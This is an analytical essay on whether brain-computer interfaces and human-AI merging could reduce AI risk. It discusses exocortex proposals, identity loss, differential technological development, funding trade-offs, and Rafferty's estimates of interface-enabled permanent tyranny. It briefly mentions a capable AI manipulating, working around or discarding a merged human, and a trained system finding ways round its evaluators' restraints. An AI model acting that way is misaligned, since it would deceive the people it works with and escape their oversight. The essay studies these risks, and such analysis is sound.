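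But the two researchers expect people with opposed ideologies to refuse, and think that even willing partners could be wrong about how much they agree. Two people who want to promote communism might find out after joining that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. The method would therefore work best for people who already agree, and might do little about the conflicts that make a shared AI dangerous.

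### What might become of the person

Even if all this went well and every AI remained part of a person, the future would depend on what those people wanted after the merge, which might not be what they want now. Sotala and Valpola warn that joining minds could produce "entirely new preferences" that nobody can anticipate. niplav mentions people who become drunk with power, and others whose values stop making sense to them once they understand the world better. That could happen to someone who devoted her life to saving souls and then stopped believing that souls exist.

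In 2004, Nick Bostrom described how people might gradually hand over their skills to external modules that outperform their own brains but are not conscious. They would eventually stop experiencing anything, yet they might still outcompete everyone who had refused the modules. Nobody would have to want this outcome, because each step would look like an improvement to the person taking it, who would judge it with a mind that earlier steps had already changed.

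In *The Future of the Mind*, the philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that an enhanced person would still be the same person. She imagines someone who gets a chip to improve working memory, another years later to connect to the internet, and then more and more. She asks at what point that person stops being themselves. In *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, she described to Horgan a similar case in which a shop in 2040 sells an enhancement for mathematical talent called "Human Calculator". The shop hopes to add "Merge", which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. She also wrote that Neuralink's project could amount to "suicide for the human mind", according to The Next Web (2019).

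Schneider's *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019) separates two dangers. If AI can't be conscious, people who replace the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness with chips will stop experiencing anything, even if they behave as before. If AI can be conscious, enough changes may still leave a different person in their place, and they would have ended their lives without knowing it.

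These dangers have very different implications for existential risk. If the merged being is someone new who is conscious and cares about the same things, the original person may have lost everything, but humanity has not, since generations already replace one another. If merged beings feel nothing and everyone merges, humanity could lose nearly everything of value while the control problem appears to be solved. Nobody knows whether chips can be conscious, so a plan to merge everybody would risk that loss.

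Schneider fears a death that nobody notices, so she could still worry about a gradual change that didn't feel like anything in particular. Sotala and Valpola expect that doing part of one's thinking in a device would be like this, because people are unaware of where in the brain their thinking happens and don't notice when a memory moves from the hippocampus to the cortex.

### An extension built like the brain

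The best defence of the merge also draws on Sotala and Valpola. They propose an exocortex, an artificial extension that processes information as the cortex does and gradually becomes part of the mind.

This could work only if the cortex uses roughly one method for everything, because otherwise engineers would have to copy hundreds of different ones. Some evidence suggests that it does. When researchers redirected nerve fibres from a young animal's eyes to the area that normally handles hearing, that area began to represent what the animal saw. Adults who receive visual information through a touch display on the tongue first feel a tickle and later experience something like sight.

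The exocortex would also have to take part in attention. In the theory that Sotala and Valpola rely on, each area of the cortex interprets its own input, and when several interpretations are possible, signals from other areas favour one of them. Someone who hears a muffled word that could be "bear" or "pear" will probably hear "pear" while looking at a bowl of fruit. As the areas influence one another, they settle on the same object, and the person attends to it. An exocortex that followed the same rules and had enough connections could take part in this process. The brain and the device would each have to learn what the other's signals meant, which would probably take months or years. Knowledge could then spread from the brain to the device, much as it moves between brain areas.

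An extension like this would avoid several of the objections. Nobody would link with a finished AGI, so no AGI would have to be aligned beforehand, and there would be no second party with a reason to remove the person. The person might also keep roughly human motives, as the passage quoted under niplav's post suggests.

Sotala and Valpola leave open whether one mind can share memories with another without also passing on its values and goals, and whether the whole cortex works the same way. An exocortex would extend only the cortex, while much of human motivation comes from older structures beneath it. A person's motives would probably be safest as long as those structures remained biological. But Sotala and Valpola expect the exocortex to take over as the brain ages, and they acknowledge that replacing a whole brain would require artificial versions of the other regions too.

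The process that makes the device part of the mind also gives the device write access to it. A device that can tip the balance between "bear" and "pear" can also tip it between an alarming and a comforting interpretation of events, and the person would feel that they had simply noticed something. As long as the exocortex contains only what the person has learned, this is no worse than having an ordinary mind. But the earlier objections return if a company updates the device's software or a user adds an AI module to keep up with colleagues.

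Competition would encourage people to add such modules. Sotala and Valpola give an example with minds that have moved entirely onto computers. If the best worker in a profession were only a tenth of a percent better than the second best and willing to be copied, every employer might choose a copy of that worker. This selection would favour productive minds that care little about preserving their own identity. Even if each exocortex preserved its owner's motives, the population could end up with very different ones.

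### Starting from a human being

The LessWrong series argues instead that a few moderately enhanced people would avoid the hardest part of alignment, which the writer sees as an imbalance of power. Companies train a powerful system and then have much less capable people evaluate it, so it can find ways round their restraints. Enhanced people would be far less powerful than a superintelligence and would start out with human values. They could also observe their own minds and correct changes they didn't like, whereas a company can't see into its AI nearly as clearly.

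The writer would look for candidates with long careers of helping others, interview their friends and relatives, and check for physical signs of empathy. Having them work in a group should make it less likely that one of them changes in strange ways. The digital part of each mind would regularly translate its activity back into ordinary brain signals, so people could still notice what they were thinking. Once enhanced, the group would take one decisive action and leave humanity time to reflect on its future.

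This argument is more convincing than "we are the AI". People have thousands of years of experience with human character and very little with trained networks, and turning a good brain into a somewhat better one is mainly a biological problem. But people who start with human values won't necessarily keep them. The writer admits that most people's values are unstable when they suddenly gain power. The writer also doesn't yet know what kind of device could greatly improve someone's thinking without damaging their ability to observe their own thoughts.

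One commenter suggested choosing people who had kept difficult promises without expecting a reward, because someone who was merely kind might come to care about all possible beings and conclude that the matter in existing people's bodies had better uses. The writer agreed that commitment was important but had no principled way to select for it.

A group also offers less protection than it might seem to. Suppose ten people are selected, each with a 95% chance of being trustworthy. The chance that all ten are trustworthy is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If any one of them could cause a catastrophe alone, ten enhanced people would be more dangerous than one. If at least six had to act together, the chance that six or more were untrustworthy would be only about three in a million. But that assumes their failures are independent. A fault in the device could corrupt all ten at once, and the same series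 proposes linking people's brains until pairs of them are more like one mind than two.

Even if the ten turned out well, they would not control any AI. They would be more likely to discover how to control one, or to persuade governments to wait, but whoever built a superintelligence would still have to apply the ten's findings. The benefit would depend partly on who else had the device, because, as niplav notes, it would also speed up researchers who make AI more powerful. An exocortex that contained only its owner's knowledge would likewise make a person more capable without determining what any separate AI does.

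Merging a person with a more capable AI is safe only if the AI doesn't manipulate them, work around them or drop them when they slow it down. Anyone who could build such an AI would already have solved the control problem, which the merge was meant to solve, so alignment has to come before an interface for merging. An early interface could more plausibly reduce the risk by enhancing people's abilities, but only to the extent that this helps them align AI or work toward a pause.

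## What hurrying the interface could make worse

If brain-computer interfaces arrived earlier, dictators and the people trying to build superintelligence as fast as they can would also get them sooner. Anyone who wants to hurry the interfaces has to weigh these drawbacks against the benefits.

### Why the order of inventions matters

Bostrom proposed differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002), which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. He doubted that anyone could stop a technology with large commercial potential, but thought people could influence how quickly each technology arrives and perhaps which comes first. For example, vaccines should come before new biological weapons, even if both will exist eventually.

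His list of technologies worth pursuing vigorously included intelligence augmentation, because smarter people might deal better with many dangers. It also included surveillance and superintelligence, which he thought could help people defend themselves against nanotechnology. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people would still class work on superintelligence as protective, and expects surveillance to increase risk by default. If two items on the list can lose support, augmentation could too.

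Well-informed people have told Nielsen that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive, and others that they are obviously offensive. The first group expects interfaces to put people on a more equal footing with AI, while the second expects companies or governments to use them to dominate individuals. The two groups may disagree only because they have different devices in mind. Nielsen recommends asking several independent evaluators, and asking again regularly because the answer can change.

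### Enhanced people on both sides

Suppose that building superintelligence takes 100 units of work, and AI companies do ten units a year. Making it safe takes 60 units, and safety researchers do five a year. The safety work they finish before superintelligence arrives is:

safety work done = safety work per year × (100 ÷ AI-building work per year)

| AI-building work | Safety work | Years until superintelligence | Safety work done by then |
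|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | Normal speed | 10 | 50 |
| Twice as fast | Twice as fast | 5 | 50 |
| Normal speed | Twice as fast | 10 | 100 |
| Twice as fast | 1.5 times as fast | 5 | 37.5 |

If enhancement doubles both speeds, the researchers still finish only 50 of the 60 units. There are also five fewer years for everything that enhancement doesn't speed up, such as passing laws.

Enhancement helps only if it speeds up safety work more than it speeds up AI-building. It might do so even if safety researchers and AI developers both had it. AI companies need chips, electricity and long experiments, and cleverer staff can only partly make up for a shortage of these. If alignment depends more on finding a few very difficult ideas, better thinking should help it more. But safety research can also make AI more useful. Researchers interested in safety did much of the early work on training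 AI systems with people's ratings of their answers, and companies then used the method to turn language models into popular products.

Giving the interface only to safety researchers would help as long as they kept working on safety. Suppose ten of them receive implants, and each adds 5% to the speed of the field they work in. If all ten work on safety, the amount of safety work done before superintelligence arrives rises from 50 units to 75, which is more than enough. If three of them take jobs at AI companies, superintelligence arrives after 8.7 years instead of ten, and just under 59 units of safety work are done by then.

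These effects and the implants' benefits would both be smaller if AI systems were already doing most AI research by the time the implants were ready.

### What brain research could teach AI developers first

An AI developer can use a discovery about the brain long before a surgeon can. If neuroscientists worked out how people learn so much from a single example, a developer could try the same principle in software within days. An enhancement device would also need durable electrodes, a way to translate between the device and a particular person's thoughts, and years of trials. Interface research might therefore produce AGI first, as tsvibt and Shulman warn emulation research might.

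Neuroscience has helped AI before. The first artificial neural networks were simplified models of neurons, and early networks for recognizing images borrowed their layered structure from studies of vision in cats. Today's language models owe much more to computing power and data than to neuroscience. Milan Cvitkovic's *Cause Area* (2022), a proposal to donors about neurotechnology, treats as open questions how much knowledge of the brain speeds up AI and whether it makes the resulting systems safer or more dangerous.

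AI systems that copy the brain's methods could be safer if they also gained something like human motives, but developers might reproduce human intelligence without whatever makes people care about one another.

Suppose extra brain research brings the interface forward from 2041 to 2038. If it also brings superintelligence forward from 2040 to 2039, the interface arrives a year before superintelligence instead of a year after. If it brings superintelligence forward to 2037, the interface still arrives a year after, and alignment researchers have three fewer years to work.

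This danger is small if current methods lead to AGI by about 2030, because new brain research would hardly have time to contribute. It is larger if those methods stall and AGI takes decades, but that is also when the interface is most likely to be ready in time. People who expect a slow path to AGI therefore have the most reason both to fund the interface and to worry about this side effect.

### How an interface could make tyranny permanent

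Secret police can follow people and read their letters, but they can't see what a careful party member privately believes. Rafferty (2021) argues that interfaces could remove this protection in two ways.

Devices that read from the brain could reveal disloyalty before anyone acted on it or mentioned it. A government might match a person's emotions with what they were thinking about, and so learn how they felt about its leader. Rafferty considers devices that write to the brain the greater threat. A government could use them to cause pain whenever someone had a rebellious thought, stimulate affection for the state, or suppress anger so that dissent never formed.

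In a 2020 version of the argument, he explained why such a government might last. Nuclear weapons already deter invasion, and implants would remove the threat from opponents at home. Democracies could still collapse into dictatorships, but the change would be irreversible. If 2% of the remaining democracies collapsed each decade, half would be gone after about 340 years.

The 2020 version also estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe of this kind within a century. It multiplied a 70% chance that people develop and widely adopt suitable interfaces, a 30% chance that some governments use them to control their populations, a 5% chance that such rule spreads around the world, a 90% chance that it reaches practically everyone, and a 90% chance that it then lasts indefinitely:

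0.7 × 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.85%

Rafferty meant these figures to be low. With a less cautious set (85%, 70%, 10%, 95% and 95%), the result was 5.4%. He was only moderately confident that his estimates were within a factor of ten of the true values. For comparison, he cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 0.1% for existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the same period.

Shulman thought the 70% was too high. Experiments on living brains are slow and difficult, so he expected AGI to arrive before such thorough mind-reading and control. Rafferty had assumed the technology would come first, partly because a 2011 survey gave AGI only a 50% chance of arriving by 2100. Most of the forecasts discussed earlier predict AGI far sooner, which favours Shulman's view. But he also thought the 5% for worldwide spread was too low, since a country ahead in AI could outgrow the others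 without invading them.

He added that free societies could use the same technology to protect themselves. Soldiers could swear to uphold the constitution while an openly inspected device checked that they meant it. This would work only if citizens could trust the inspectors, whom a government planning a coup would want to replace first.

Mind-reading may also be too unreliable for policing thought. A government might have to calibrate the device separately for every citizen, since each brain represents thoughts differently. One of Rafferty's readers suggested that people might learn to think forbidden thoughts in forms the device couldn't detect.

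A dictator might not need much accuracy, though. Suppose 1% of ten million adults oppose the government and the rest are loyal, and a device classifies 90% of each group correctly. It would identify 90,000 opponents and wrongly accuse 990,000 loyal citizens. A ruler willing to punish innocent people could still use the device, even though a fair court could not, and fear of it might silence many others.

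It is harder to see why the regime would last forever. Somebody has to operate the devices, and rulers die, quarrel and change their minds. Another reader pointed out that the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fell because his security services turned against him, and that the crowds in the streets played little part. Rafferty answers that a ruler could put implants in officials and even heirs to keep them loyal. That might prevent many coups, but it would give enormous power to whoever controls the implants after the ruler dies.

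A ruler with obedient AI may not need implants to control people. AI could monitor what everyone says and does, and robots could replace soldiers who might refuse orders. If so, brain-computer interfaces would add little to the risk of tyranny in a world with controllable superintelligence, but more in a world where AI progressed slowly.

Rafferty estimates the risk if interfaces spread, and most of that risk might remain even if nobody hurried them. Hurrying mainly adds years of exposure. If the devices would otherwise exist for 50 of the years his estimate covers, and the risk is spread evenly over those years, having them five years sooner adds about 0.09 percentage points on his low estimate and 0.54 on his high one. In the invented funding example from earlier, hurrying the interface lowered the risk from AI by 0.3 points, so hurrying would still be worthwhile on the low estimate but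 not on the high one.

### Choosing which interfaces to hurry

Restricting early access is one way to limit the damage. Ten implants are too few to police a population with, and ten users are easier to watch than ten million. But a government or company that saw the implants succeed would want its own. Interfaces don't need a scarce material like enriched uranium, so Rafferty expected their spread to be hard to prevent. Armies and intelligence services are also likely early users. According to one of his readers, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, used scalp sensors to let analysts search images ten times as fast without losing accuracy.

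Another idea is to improve wisdom and cooperation before raw ability. One reader of *Cause Area* expected gains in wisdom and intelligence to be the greatest benefit of neurotechnology, and another wanted more work on how to measure wisdom. Without a measure, developers can't tell whether a device improves it. It also isn't obvious which emotions to encourage. Cvitkovic warns that a device that increased empathy might make society dangerously tolerant of antisocial behaviour. Similarly, more trusting negotiators might reach an agreement sooner, but they would be easier to cheat.

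Cvitkovic's proposal, differential neurotechnology development, applies Bostrom's principle to neurotechnology, in which he includes drugs and gene therapies. Donors would try to get the most beneficial or protective neurotechnologies built first, instead of speeding up everything. He suggests that read-only sensors might be useful for AI safety while avoiding most of the danger of manipulation.

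Such sensors would also rule out Rafferty's second mechanism, but not his first. A device that could check whether a president is sincere about a treaty could also check whether a citizen sincerely supports the president. Only rules about who may use it, and on whom, could permit one use and prevent the other.

*Cause Area* also proposes forecasting research, open-source software that lets outsiders inspect how devices work, and help recruiting healthy volunteers for trials. A patent pool, through which companies would share rights to important inventions, would cost less than $100,000 to start and might keep a single company from controlling the field. Building protective devices directly would cost far more. Three teams were ready to start projects that needed tens of millions of dollars over about five years.

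Some readers with experience in the field were sceptical. One had left the field for investing after concluding that it was stuck. Tissue around the brain blurs the signals that reach sensors outside the head, and scar tissue forms around implanted electrodes. Cvitkovic replied that ultrasound, electrodes in blood vessels and light-sensitive cells could get round these problems, and that a device might matter for AI safety even if few people adopted it. He thought a concerted effort could produce much better devices within one to two decades, which would be too late for a 2030 deadline but perhaps not for a 2040 one.

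Choosing projects by their effects also requires predicting those effects. A sensor built to study human values could become part of an interrogation device. Donors can favour designs that would be hard to misuse, such as a sensor that works only in a large, shielded room, but a competitor may later build a version without that limitation.

### Neural-data law and who pays

*Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Dangers of Neurocapitalism* (2020) argues that people must act before the technology appears. Some lawmakers have started. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the headset company Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data.

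In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. Montana's protections took effect in October 2025 and Connecticut's in July 2026. In September 2025, senators introduced the MIND Act, a federal bill that would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study how to regulate neural data. UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology that November.

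The state laws mainly govern what companies do with information about consumers. They offer much less protection against a government, which can demand the data that companies hold or change the law. They also do little about stimulation. A dictatorship, where Rafferty's argument is most worrying, can ignore them altogether.

Laws could still limit how much brain data there is to misuse. If they required devices to process signals on the spot and delete the recordings, a later government would have no archive to seize. This requirement would conflict with the plan to train AI on brain data from many people, which depends on such an archive. Faster development would also leave lawmakers less time to settle the rules before companies and customers had a stake in them.

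Private investors increasingly decide what gets built. Neuralink raised $650 million in June 2025, and Merge Labs raised $252 million in January 2026. Funding for the BRAIN Initiative, the US government's main programme for developing tools to study the brain, fell from $680 million in 2023 to $321 million in 2025. Investors want products that sell, and they have no particular reason to prioritise protective ones.

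### What else the money and talent could do

In 2022, *Cause Area* estimated that the world spent about $4 billion a year on developing neurotechnology for the brain and spinal cord, not counting drugs. It said this figure could be off by half in either direction. Another $40 million a year from a donor would increase the total by 1%. If progress sped up in proportion, a 15-year wait would shrink by about eight weeks, at a total cost of nearly $600 million.

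Suppose alignment research receives $400 million a year. The same $40 million a year would increase that by 10%. Over six years, the additional $240 million would pay for about seven months' worth of research. New researchers would probably accomplish less than experienced ones, but even a third of that gain would exceed eight weeks. A week of alignment research and a week's progress on interfaces may not be equally valuable. Someone who thinks unaided people can't solve alignment would put little value on the seven months, though they might still prefer to spend the money on slowing AI.

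Shulman made a similar point about the cost of the field. Anyone who wanted to speed it up enough to matter would probably have to influence how others spend their money, or pick better projects than they do. The calculation above therefore underestimates what a well-chosen project could achieve. Hardly anyone funds interfaces specifically for AI safety, so $40 million could transform that small area while barely affecting the field as a whole. A donor would need a particular device in mind and a reason to think that companies won't build it anyway.

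Neurotechnology and AI safety compete more for money than for talent, because neurotechnology mostly needs neurobiologists and biomedical engineers, few of whom would otherwise work on AI safety. But a machine-learning engineer who leaves alignment research to write neural decoders gives up work that could reduce the risk without waiting for an implant.
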